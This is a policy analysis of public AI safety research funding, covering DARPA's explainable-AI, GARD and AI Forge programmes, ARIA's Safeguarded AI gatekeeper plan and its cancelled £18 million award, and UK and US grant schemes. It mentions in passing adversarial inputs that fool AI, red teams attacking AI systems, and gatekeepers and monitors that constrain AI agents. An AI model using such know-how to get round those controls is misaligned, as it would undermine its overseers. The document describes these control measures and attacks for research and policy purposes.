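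The European Court of Auditors has already questioned one of the moonshots, the goal for Europe to be the first to supply electricity from nuclear fusion to the grid, by 2034. It pointed out that changes to ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, had delayed the end of that project by 17 years, to 2059. A date that politicians choose for its appeal makes a goal easy to check, but it gives researchers little guidance if they know from the start that they will miss it. The Court plans to publish in 2027, Horizon Europe's final year, a report on how the programme is governed.

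## AI safety programmes: DARPA, ARIA and government research funds

The EU missions set goals in 2021 that should still make sense in 2030, but AI safety programmes can't plan that far ahead. DARPA and ARIA both designed research around the AI of the day, and within a few years companies had built far more capable systems. Such rapid progress makes additionality harder to judge. It also led ARIA to take the rare step of cancelling a large award because it expected the results to arrive without public money.

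### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

In 2015 DARPA began planning its Explainable AI (XAI) programme. Early AI systems could explain an answer by listing the logical steps that led to it, but they were expensive to build and broke easily. The neural networks that replaced them learn from examples and store what they learn as huge sets of numbers. When the software flags a photograph, an analyst cannot tell from those numbers whether the software found a missile launcher or a smudge on the lens.

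DARPA's programme on explainable AI began in May 2017, after a year of surveying researchers and a call for proposals in August 2016. Eleven teams developed AI that could explain its answers, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. The programme's managers assumed that the most accurate systems were the hardest to explain, and wanted to offer users a range of trade-offs between accuracy and explainability. Some teams built models whose structure people can follow, and others altered neural networks to produce an explanation with each answer. A third approach explained a network without examining its internal workings. Researchers varied the input, observed how the output changed, and fitted a simpler model to the pattern.

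Accuracy and explanation conflicted less than the programme's managers had expected. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, the programme's second manager, describes a Berkeley technique that checked whether a network was using the same parts of a picture that had mattered in training. The slides report that it raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 percent for identifying birds and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent for aircraft.

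About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, most of them online and unsupervised. They preferred AI that explained its decisions, but explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of reading them could make performance worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong. Letting people correct the system raised their trust more than explanations alone did.

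People can like an explanation without making better decisions because of it. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) compared people who worked alone, people who saw an AI's prediction, and people who saw the prediction with an explanation. People tended to be more accurate when they saw a prediction, but there was no conclusive evidence that explanations improved accuracy further. Participants could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, and explanations made no significant difference to this ability.

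One DARPA-funded team had more success by adapting the Army's after-action review, a structured discussion of what happened and why, into a procedure for assessing an AI. People who followed it found more of the AI's reasoning flaws, with fewer false alarms, than those who had only the explanations.

The programme's design makes its methods hard to compare. DARPA had planned to test every team on one of two common problems, but the managers decided that covering many subjects would be more valuable. The evaluators then scored how well each team had designed its user study rather than how well its explanations worked. The psychology team was supposed to produce a computer model of how people understand explanations, but this proved too ambitious, and it produced descriptive models instead.

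### Whether DARPA created the field

Research on explanation grew quickly during the programme, and its managers believe that it stimulated work inside and outside DARPA. They have some grounds for this, since the teams published their code and papers in a public toolkit. But several influential methods existed before the first contract, including LIME, which fits a simple model to a complex one's answers. The success of neural networks also gave many people a reason to want explanations. The subject was not new either, and *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for the programme, includes a long chapter on the history of explanation in AI.

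The user studies were probably DARPA's clearest contribution. Its managers found that researchers often needed a push to work outside their own discipline, and that the best teams combined computer scientists with psychologists. A computer scientist can publish a new way to highlight part of a picture without testing whether it helps anyone, so without DARPA there would probably have been many new methods but fewer tests on people. DARPA could have checked this cheaply by tracking the teams whose proposals it rejected and counting how many studied explanation anyway.

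In 2021 the managers also wrote that fears of an AI apocalypse had receded. ChatGPT appeared the following year, and the question changed from why a program had labelled a picture a certain way to why it had taken a long series of actions. Five years after the programme ended, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) still describes many methods of interpretability, the study of how AI systems reach their outputs, as only correlational. It adds that they do not scale to larger models and that automating explanations could produce fluent but untrue accounts. The programme's lessons about testing people have probably lasted better than its methods.

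### What DARPA funds now

A second finished programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), developed defences for AI against inputs designed to fool it, such as a sticker that makes software mistake a tank for a school bus. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD's final year and that DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office. As with seL4, DARPA built on work that others had started. DARPA (2021) acknowledged that researchers had first developed the toolbox behind GARD's test system outside the programme, and that GARD was turning it into a standard.

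Several newer DARPA programmes continue this work. CLARA aims to combine machine learning with automated logical proof, and Granted, a grants website, puts its awards at up to $2 million per team. SABER is to set up a red team to attack AI-enabled battlefield systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*. AIQ develops ways to measure when people can trust AI in high-stakes settings, according to *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* by Kitware, a contractor.

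AI Forge is the programme most openly concerned with steering AI. DARPA runs it with the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI. It pays universities to study interpretability, AI control (making AI reliably do what people intend) and resistance to attack. Eight AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies helped choose the 15 research challenges. DARPA argues that companies neglect these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff, so its funding supports work that would not otherwise be done. It hopes that early results will persuade companies to invest and so "steer the broader AI community".

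The argument is stronger for some challenges than for others. Few commercial customers need an AI agent that can work across several levels of classified information without leaking any of it. But the leading AI companies already study interpretability, and they have a strong commercial interest in agents that follow instructions. One of the five interpretability challenges is also meant to advance AI that can plan and carry out scientific research by computer. The challenge is mainly about checking such work, which is useful, but counting all of it as safety research would overstate the total. NSF says it also aims to help industry and federal agencies adopt AI faster, which may work against steering the technology toward safety.

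AI Forge projects last 12 months, and the first cycle capped each one at $1.5 million, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the programme's public site. By August 2026, 129 institutions had signed up but no project was running yet. DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months, which suits a fast-changing subject. But a doctoral degree takes about five years, so a university that hires a student for one of these projects has to find other money for the rest of the degree.

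### The plan for Safeguarded AI

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024. It aimed to provide the kind of numerical safety guarantee that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page first described a plan for researchers to combine mathematical models of the world with proofs to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks and limits what other AI agents do.

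The guarantee needs a mathematical description of the AI's surroundings (the world model), a specification of what must not happen, and a proof that the AI's actions will meet the specification if the world model is right. Suppose a neural network controls the pump that drains a reservoir that can hold 100 units of water. The world model assumes that at most 10 units flow in each hour, and the specification is that the level must never exceed 100.

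An engineer could prove that a level starting at 80 or below never passes 90 by showing that the network always pumps out at least 12 units an hour when the level is above 80. The level would then fall by at least 2 units an hour whenever it is above 80, and from 80 or below it can rise to at most 90 in an hour. A computer can check this proof without anyone understanding how the network decides.

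But if a storm brings 30 units in an hour, the reservoir can overflow even though the proof is correct. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, therefore includes a backup controller and a monitor that warns people when readings no longer fit the model. Real specifications would also use probabilities, for instance by limiting how much an AI may raise the chance of a blackout compared with doing nothing.

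Nobody can write such a proof by hand for a power grid. One solution is to train a second neural network to produce a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check, like the solution to a sudoku. As with software proofs, nobody needs to trust the AI that finds it.

ARIA divided the work into three technical areas. In the first, teams would build the languages and software for models, specifications and proofs. In the second, they would train AI to use these tools, and in the third, they would apply the results to problems such as balancing an energy grid or designing clinical trials.

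### The cancelled award

ARIA planned to spend £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, on a single award for the second area. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for proposals ARIA published that June, barred companies and universities from receiving the award directly. The winner had to be a non-profit in Britain with strong security and a board committed to the public interest, and had to raise at least £3.6 million from other sources. ARIA had already paid several teams to prepare full proposals.

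The call included an unusually good question about additionality. Applicants had to measure how well off-the-shelf tools already did the job and predict how those results would change over two years, allowing for general progress in AI. Most funders ask applicants what they will achieve, but not how much of it would happen without the funding.

ARIA then cancelled the competition. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview published on 28 November 2025, programme director David Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI, showed the same trend. Dalrymple had come to think it more likely than not that ARIA would choose no winner, because "we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default". When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology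 officer asked why they didn't stop at once, and the chief executive agreed that they should.

The £18 million went to the first area, the tools. ARIA also widened that area's scope from controlling physical systems to checking software, hardware and groups of AI agents.

Dalrymple was in effect estimating how much time the award would have saved. Suppose the non-profit would have trained an AI to write good proofs about power grids by December 2027, when the programme ends. If ordinary commercial models would reach that level in December 2030, the award would save three years. If they would reach it in June 2027, the award would save no time and all £18 million would be deadweight. The National Research Council's five-year rule for energy research would have greatly overstated the award's benefit.

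ARIA deserves credit for deciding this before spending the money. ARPA-E's managers have the same freedom but seldom use it, and Dalrymple had little to gain from cancelling a large part of the programme. Keeping the money in the programme made the decision easier than it looks, though. ARIA concluded that £18 million would do more good in the first area than in the second, which is easier to show than that it would do more good there than anywhere else.

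### Whether the forecast was right

An £18 million team that began hiring in January 2026 would almost certainly have fallen behind AI companies at general proof-writing within the year. During 2026 AI systems wrote complete machine-checked proofs, some of them millions of lines long, of famous theorems and of conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to settle. Progress in ordinary programming was also fast. Ammann cites a test in which an AI model rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would have taken a person 2 to 17 weeks.

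Under the award, the team would also have helped specialists build mathematical models of complicated real systems and trained controllers that others could verify. A proof in mathematics starts from agreed definitions, whereas a proof about a power grid starts from a description of the grid, which may be wrong. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence that this part of the work would have succeeded.

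The award would also have created a secure organisation with no shareholders, which ARIA wanted to offer an alternative way of developing powerful AI. Companies may develop the capabilities without the award, but they won't create an independent competitor to themselves. Dalrymple's explanation covers only the capabilities, although the institution was arguably the part less likely to exist without public funding. ARIA may have judged that £18 million was too little to build a credible institution, but it has not said so.

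ARIA's new choice should also face the test that the old one failed. Ammann's plan starts from the observation that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams once wrote in months. If so, AI may soon write much of the verification software that ARIA is paying for. The argument for funding it anyway is that today's proof tools suit people working one at a time, while AI agents need something different, such as storage that accepts a new fact only with a valid proof. Companies also tend to underinvest in common open standards, because their competitors benefit from them. The bet is reasonable, but it depends on a forecast, as the cancelled award did.

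The tools are more likely to stay useful as AI improves, because better AI makes them more valuable. The cancelled team would have competed with the companies' models. Dalrymple expects AI companies to use the open-source tools as training material for formal reasoning, and calls this a benefit to both sides. This is probably a good exchange if the companies learn to write software that comes with proofs, but it would also make their models more capable by improving their reasoning about everything else.

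### From safer AI to protection against AI

The programme's aim also changed. It originally aimed partly to persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should operate only through a gatekeeper. The gatekeeper was meant as a substitute technology, a safer way to use AI than the open-ended chatbot. By May 2026 Ammann thought timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, and the programme turned to making society more resilient.

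ARIA gives a related reason for dropping another planned call, for applications in energy, transport and similar systems. The programme had relied on the possibility that companies might not make the riskiest AI openly available, and ARIA says events "falsified" this. Once people could buy powerful general-purpose AI directly (the dirty technology, in the economists' terms), they had less reason to wait for a restricted version (the clean one).

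The applications now focus on cybersecurity. Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall as the first demonstration, because power grids, water systems and air traffic control often rely on internet connections that have replaced private wires. ARIA is counting on AI to make the methods of HACMS affordable, and its chief executive is now Kathleen Fisher, the first manager of HACMS.

Ammann has taken over as director and Dalrymple has become an adviser. Teams that had begun work on applications under the earlier plan could finish. One of them, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and modelled those chains mathematically. The cybersecurity call invited some teams to build verified components and another to attack them. It closed in July 2026, and late that year the programme's page still listed the winners as due to be named "in the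 coming months". ARIA now accepts further proposals at any time and has teams work in eight-week sprints.

The change of plan used up some of the programme's time, and ARIA has little left to show that the tools work before the programme ends in December 2027. ARIA has shown that it is willing to stop work, but it has so far produced weaker evidence about the safety of any AI system.

### Government funds and what they have paid for

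Most other public money for AI safety research is awarded as ordinary grants. The largest new fund is the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that the fund launched in 2025 with backing from Canada's AI safety institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic.

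In February 2026 the fund grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first 60 projects are in eight countries. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. Griffin treats the whole £27 million as awarded, but the government described it as the total available, with a second round to come.

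| Scheme | Money | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Tools funded, cybersecurity teams still joining |
| UK Alignment Project | £27 million | 60 projects in the first round, second round planned |
| UK grants on AI's effects on society's systems | About £4 million | 20 projects |
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $10.9 million announced in 2024 | 11 projects, no new calls |
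| AI Forge | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first cycle | No project running by August |

Adding the ARIA and Alignment Project figures may count some money twice, because the UK AI Security Institute lists ARIA among the project's backers. The third row comes from Cummings (2026), *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*. Those grants, of up to £200,000 each, fund research on what happens when services such as hospitals and energy grids come to depend on AI.

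In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) funded research on the safety of machine-learning systems, including self-driving machines and chatbots, with two charities, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Cooper (2024) reports that NSF chose 11 projects. Open Philanthropy gave the programme $5 million. If all of that went into the programme's $10.9 million, the charity paid for nearly half. NSF archived the programme after two deadlines, in 2023 and 2024, which raises the question of whether NSF steered the charity or the charity steered NSF.

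According to NSF's *Super Intelligence* page, the agency spends over $700 million a year on AI, so the $10.9 million is less than 1.6 percent of one year's total. Other NSF grants must include some safety research, but keyword searches can't find it. Under an executive order of September 2026, the agency is replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and it now says on its website that it has invested in super intelligence research since the early 1960s. This relabelling will confuse anyone who later uses keywords to compare spending before and after 2026.

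Canada announced its AI safety institute in November 2024 with a budget of C$50 million over five years, which also has to cover work other than research grants. The European Union funds research on "trustworthy AI" through Horizon Europe, and China's National Natural Science Foundation has a research plan on explainable AI. In both places safety is part of larger programmes, so adding up the safety spending would require someone to read and grade each project, as auditors did for nanotechnology.

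None of the grant schemes has yet published evidence that an AI system became safer. This is unsurprising for the Alignment Project, which made its first grants in February 2026. NSF has had longer and could at least publish what the 11 projects found and who uses the findings.

### Public and private money

AI companies don't publish comparable figures for safety research, and they would have the same difficulty as the nanotechnology initiative in deciding what to count. As a rough estimate, a company that employs 100 safety researchers at $1 million each a year, including computing, would spend $100 million (about £75 million) a year, nearly three times the Alignment Project's whole fund. The largest charities also fund safety research on a scale comparable to governments. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single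 call in 2025, more than the Alignment Project has raised.

A small share of the total can still matter if it goes to topics that others don't fund. An extra £5 million adds 1 percent to a topic on which companies already spend £500 million, but it would be the whole budget for a topic with no other funding. The additionality of a government fund therefore depends more on its choice of topics than on its size.

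### The case for public funding

Government funders can pay researchers who don't work for the companies whose products they study. This matters most when a finding is unwelcome to the company, such as evidence that its safety test does not predict how its model behaves in use. Outside researchers can publish that result without asking the company for permission.

These programmes are currently only partly independent of AI companies. OpenAI alone provides about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding, and Anthropic and Amazon have provided computing. Companies also helped write the AI Forge challenges. A government institute still chooses the projects, which is a safeguard, but the companies can decline to fund future rounds. The field is also small enough for roles to overlap. One recipient, LawZero, is a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the Alignment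 Project's advisory board. Such overlaps are hard to avoid, but publishing the rules for handling them would help.

The case for government funding is probably stronger for subjects that companies neglect. Companies have good reasons to make a chatbot follow instructions, but less reason to study how a water company should supervise an AI controller, or how people should agree on an acceptable risk before anyone writes it into a specification. ARIA funds research on agreeing on acceptable risk as part of its work on tools, and the British grants on hospitals and energy grids cover problems similar to supervising the controller.

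Public money also trains people, who may then take safety jobs in companies, government or universities. Counts of papers would not measure this benefit, and AI Forge's 12-month projects will provide less training than longer grants would. AI Forge also lets only American citizens and permanent residents lead projects, which excludes some of the people a new field might recruit.

### The case against it

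The main objection to new grants is that there are too few safety researchers, so the money may mostly displace other safety work. Myers's findings also suggest that attracting researchers from more distant fields is expensive. The Alignment Project's 800 applications are some evidence against this objection. Even if half were weak or relabelled existing work, several hundred teams were willing to do safety research, and the fund supported about 7.5 percent of applicants.

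If the average grant is £450,000 (£27 million divided by 60), an application is worth about £34,000 on average. Funding 240 projects would quadruple that and cost £108 million. Myers found that scientists need an increase of this size to make a modest change of subject. The British institute could try a smaller version by funding twice as many projects in its second round and checking whether the additional ones are any worse.

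Researchers outside the leading companies also have limited access to the best models. In 2017 a university team could train an image classifier as good as almost anyone's, so DARPA's researchers were studying models close to the best available. Few universities can now afford to train a leading model, and companies usually let outsiders use their models but not inspect their internal workings, as interpretability research often requires. Researchers can study models that anyone may download, but the results may not apply to the most capable ones.

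AI Forge and the Alignment Project both provide researchers with computing. AI Forge also promises access to companies' models, but in its first cycle this is through cloud services, so it is unclear how much of the models' inner workings researchers will see. One of its challenges avoids this problem because it involves tracing a long chain of errors without looking inside the system. Public programmes may do best at this kind of work and at research on the people and institutions that use AI.

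The third objection is that safety results also advance capabilities. The Berkeley technique from DARPA's programme made image classifiers more accurate, and ARIA expects its tools to help companies train better models. Governments often present this as an advantage. UK officials justified the Alignment Project partly by arguing that it would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, lack of trust. If people distrust AI because it is unreliable, making it reliable and then using it more is a sensible aim. But the same reasoning could lead a government to fund whatever raises trust, and in DARPA's user studies, trust and decision quality did not always rise together.

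The objection applies to some projects more than others. A better method for training AI to follow instructions makes the product more useful, so companies would probably pay for it themselves. A test that finds hidden faults gives a company little to sell. The projects that add least to capability therefore also tend to be those that companies neglect, and a funder could ask reviewers to score proposals on both criteria.

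### What funders could measure now

The Alignment Project could produce the best evidence on additionality with information it already has. It rejected about 740 applications, and some of them must have come close. In 2028 the institute could compare these with the projects that narrowly won. The grants added little if most of the rejected teams did the work anyway with charity or company money, but they steered research if those teams returned to other subjects. A comparison like Myers's, of proposals with applicants' earlier papers, would also show how far the winners had moved from their previous work.

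ARIA could measure the value of its tools directly. Every time a new AI model appears, researchers could ask it to verify the same set of programs twice, once with ARIA's tools and once with ordinary ones. Suppose a 2026 model verifies 60 of 100 programs with ARIA's tools and 20 without them, and a model released a year later verifies 95 with them and 90 without. The tools' contribution would then be to bring most of the benefit forward by about a year. No earlier programme in computing security had such an easy way to observe what would have happened without it.

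ARIA could add a control group, which HACMS lacked, to the attacks on verified components. It could give a second team the same budget and time to build a component that does the same job using ordinary methods, and have the red team attack both without knowing which was verified.

Funders could also record their forecasts before each award. Dalrymple's judgment that the capabilities would arrive "soon by default" had no date or threshold, so it is hard to tell how accurate it was. ARIA could write down a specific task, the date by which it expects commercial AI to do it without public money, and how confident it is. DARPA could do the same every six months, when it revises the AI Forge challenges. After 20 or 30 forecasts, a funder would know whether it tends to stop projects too early or too late.
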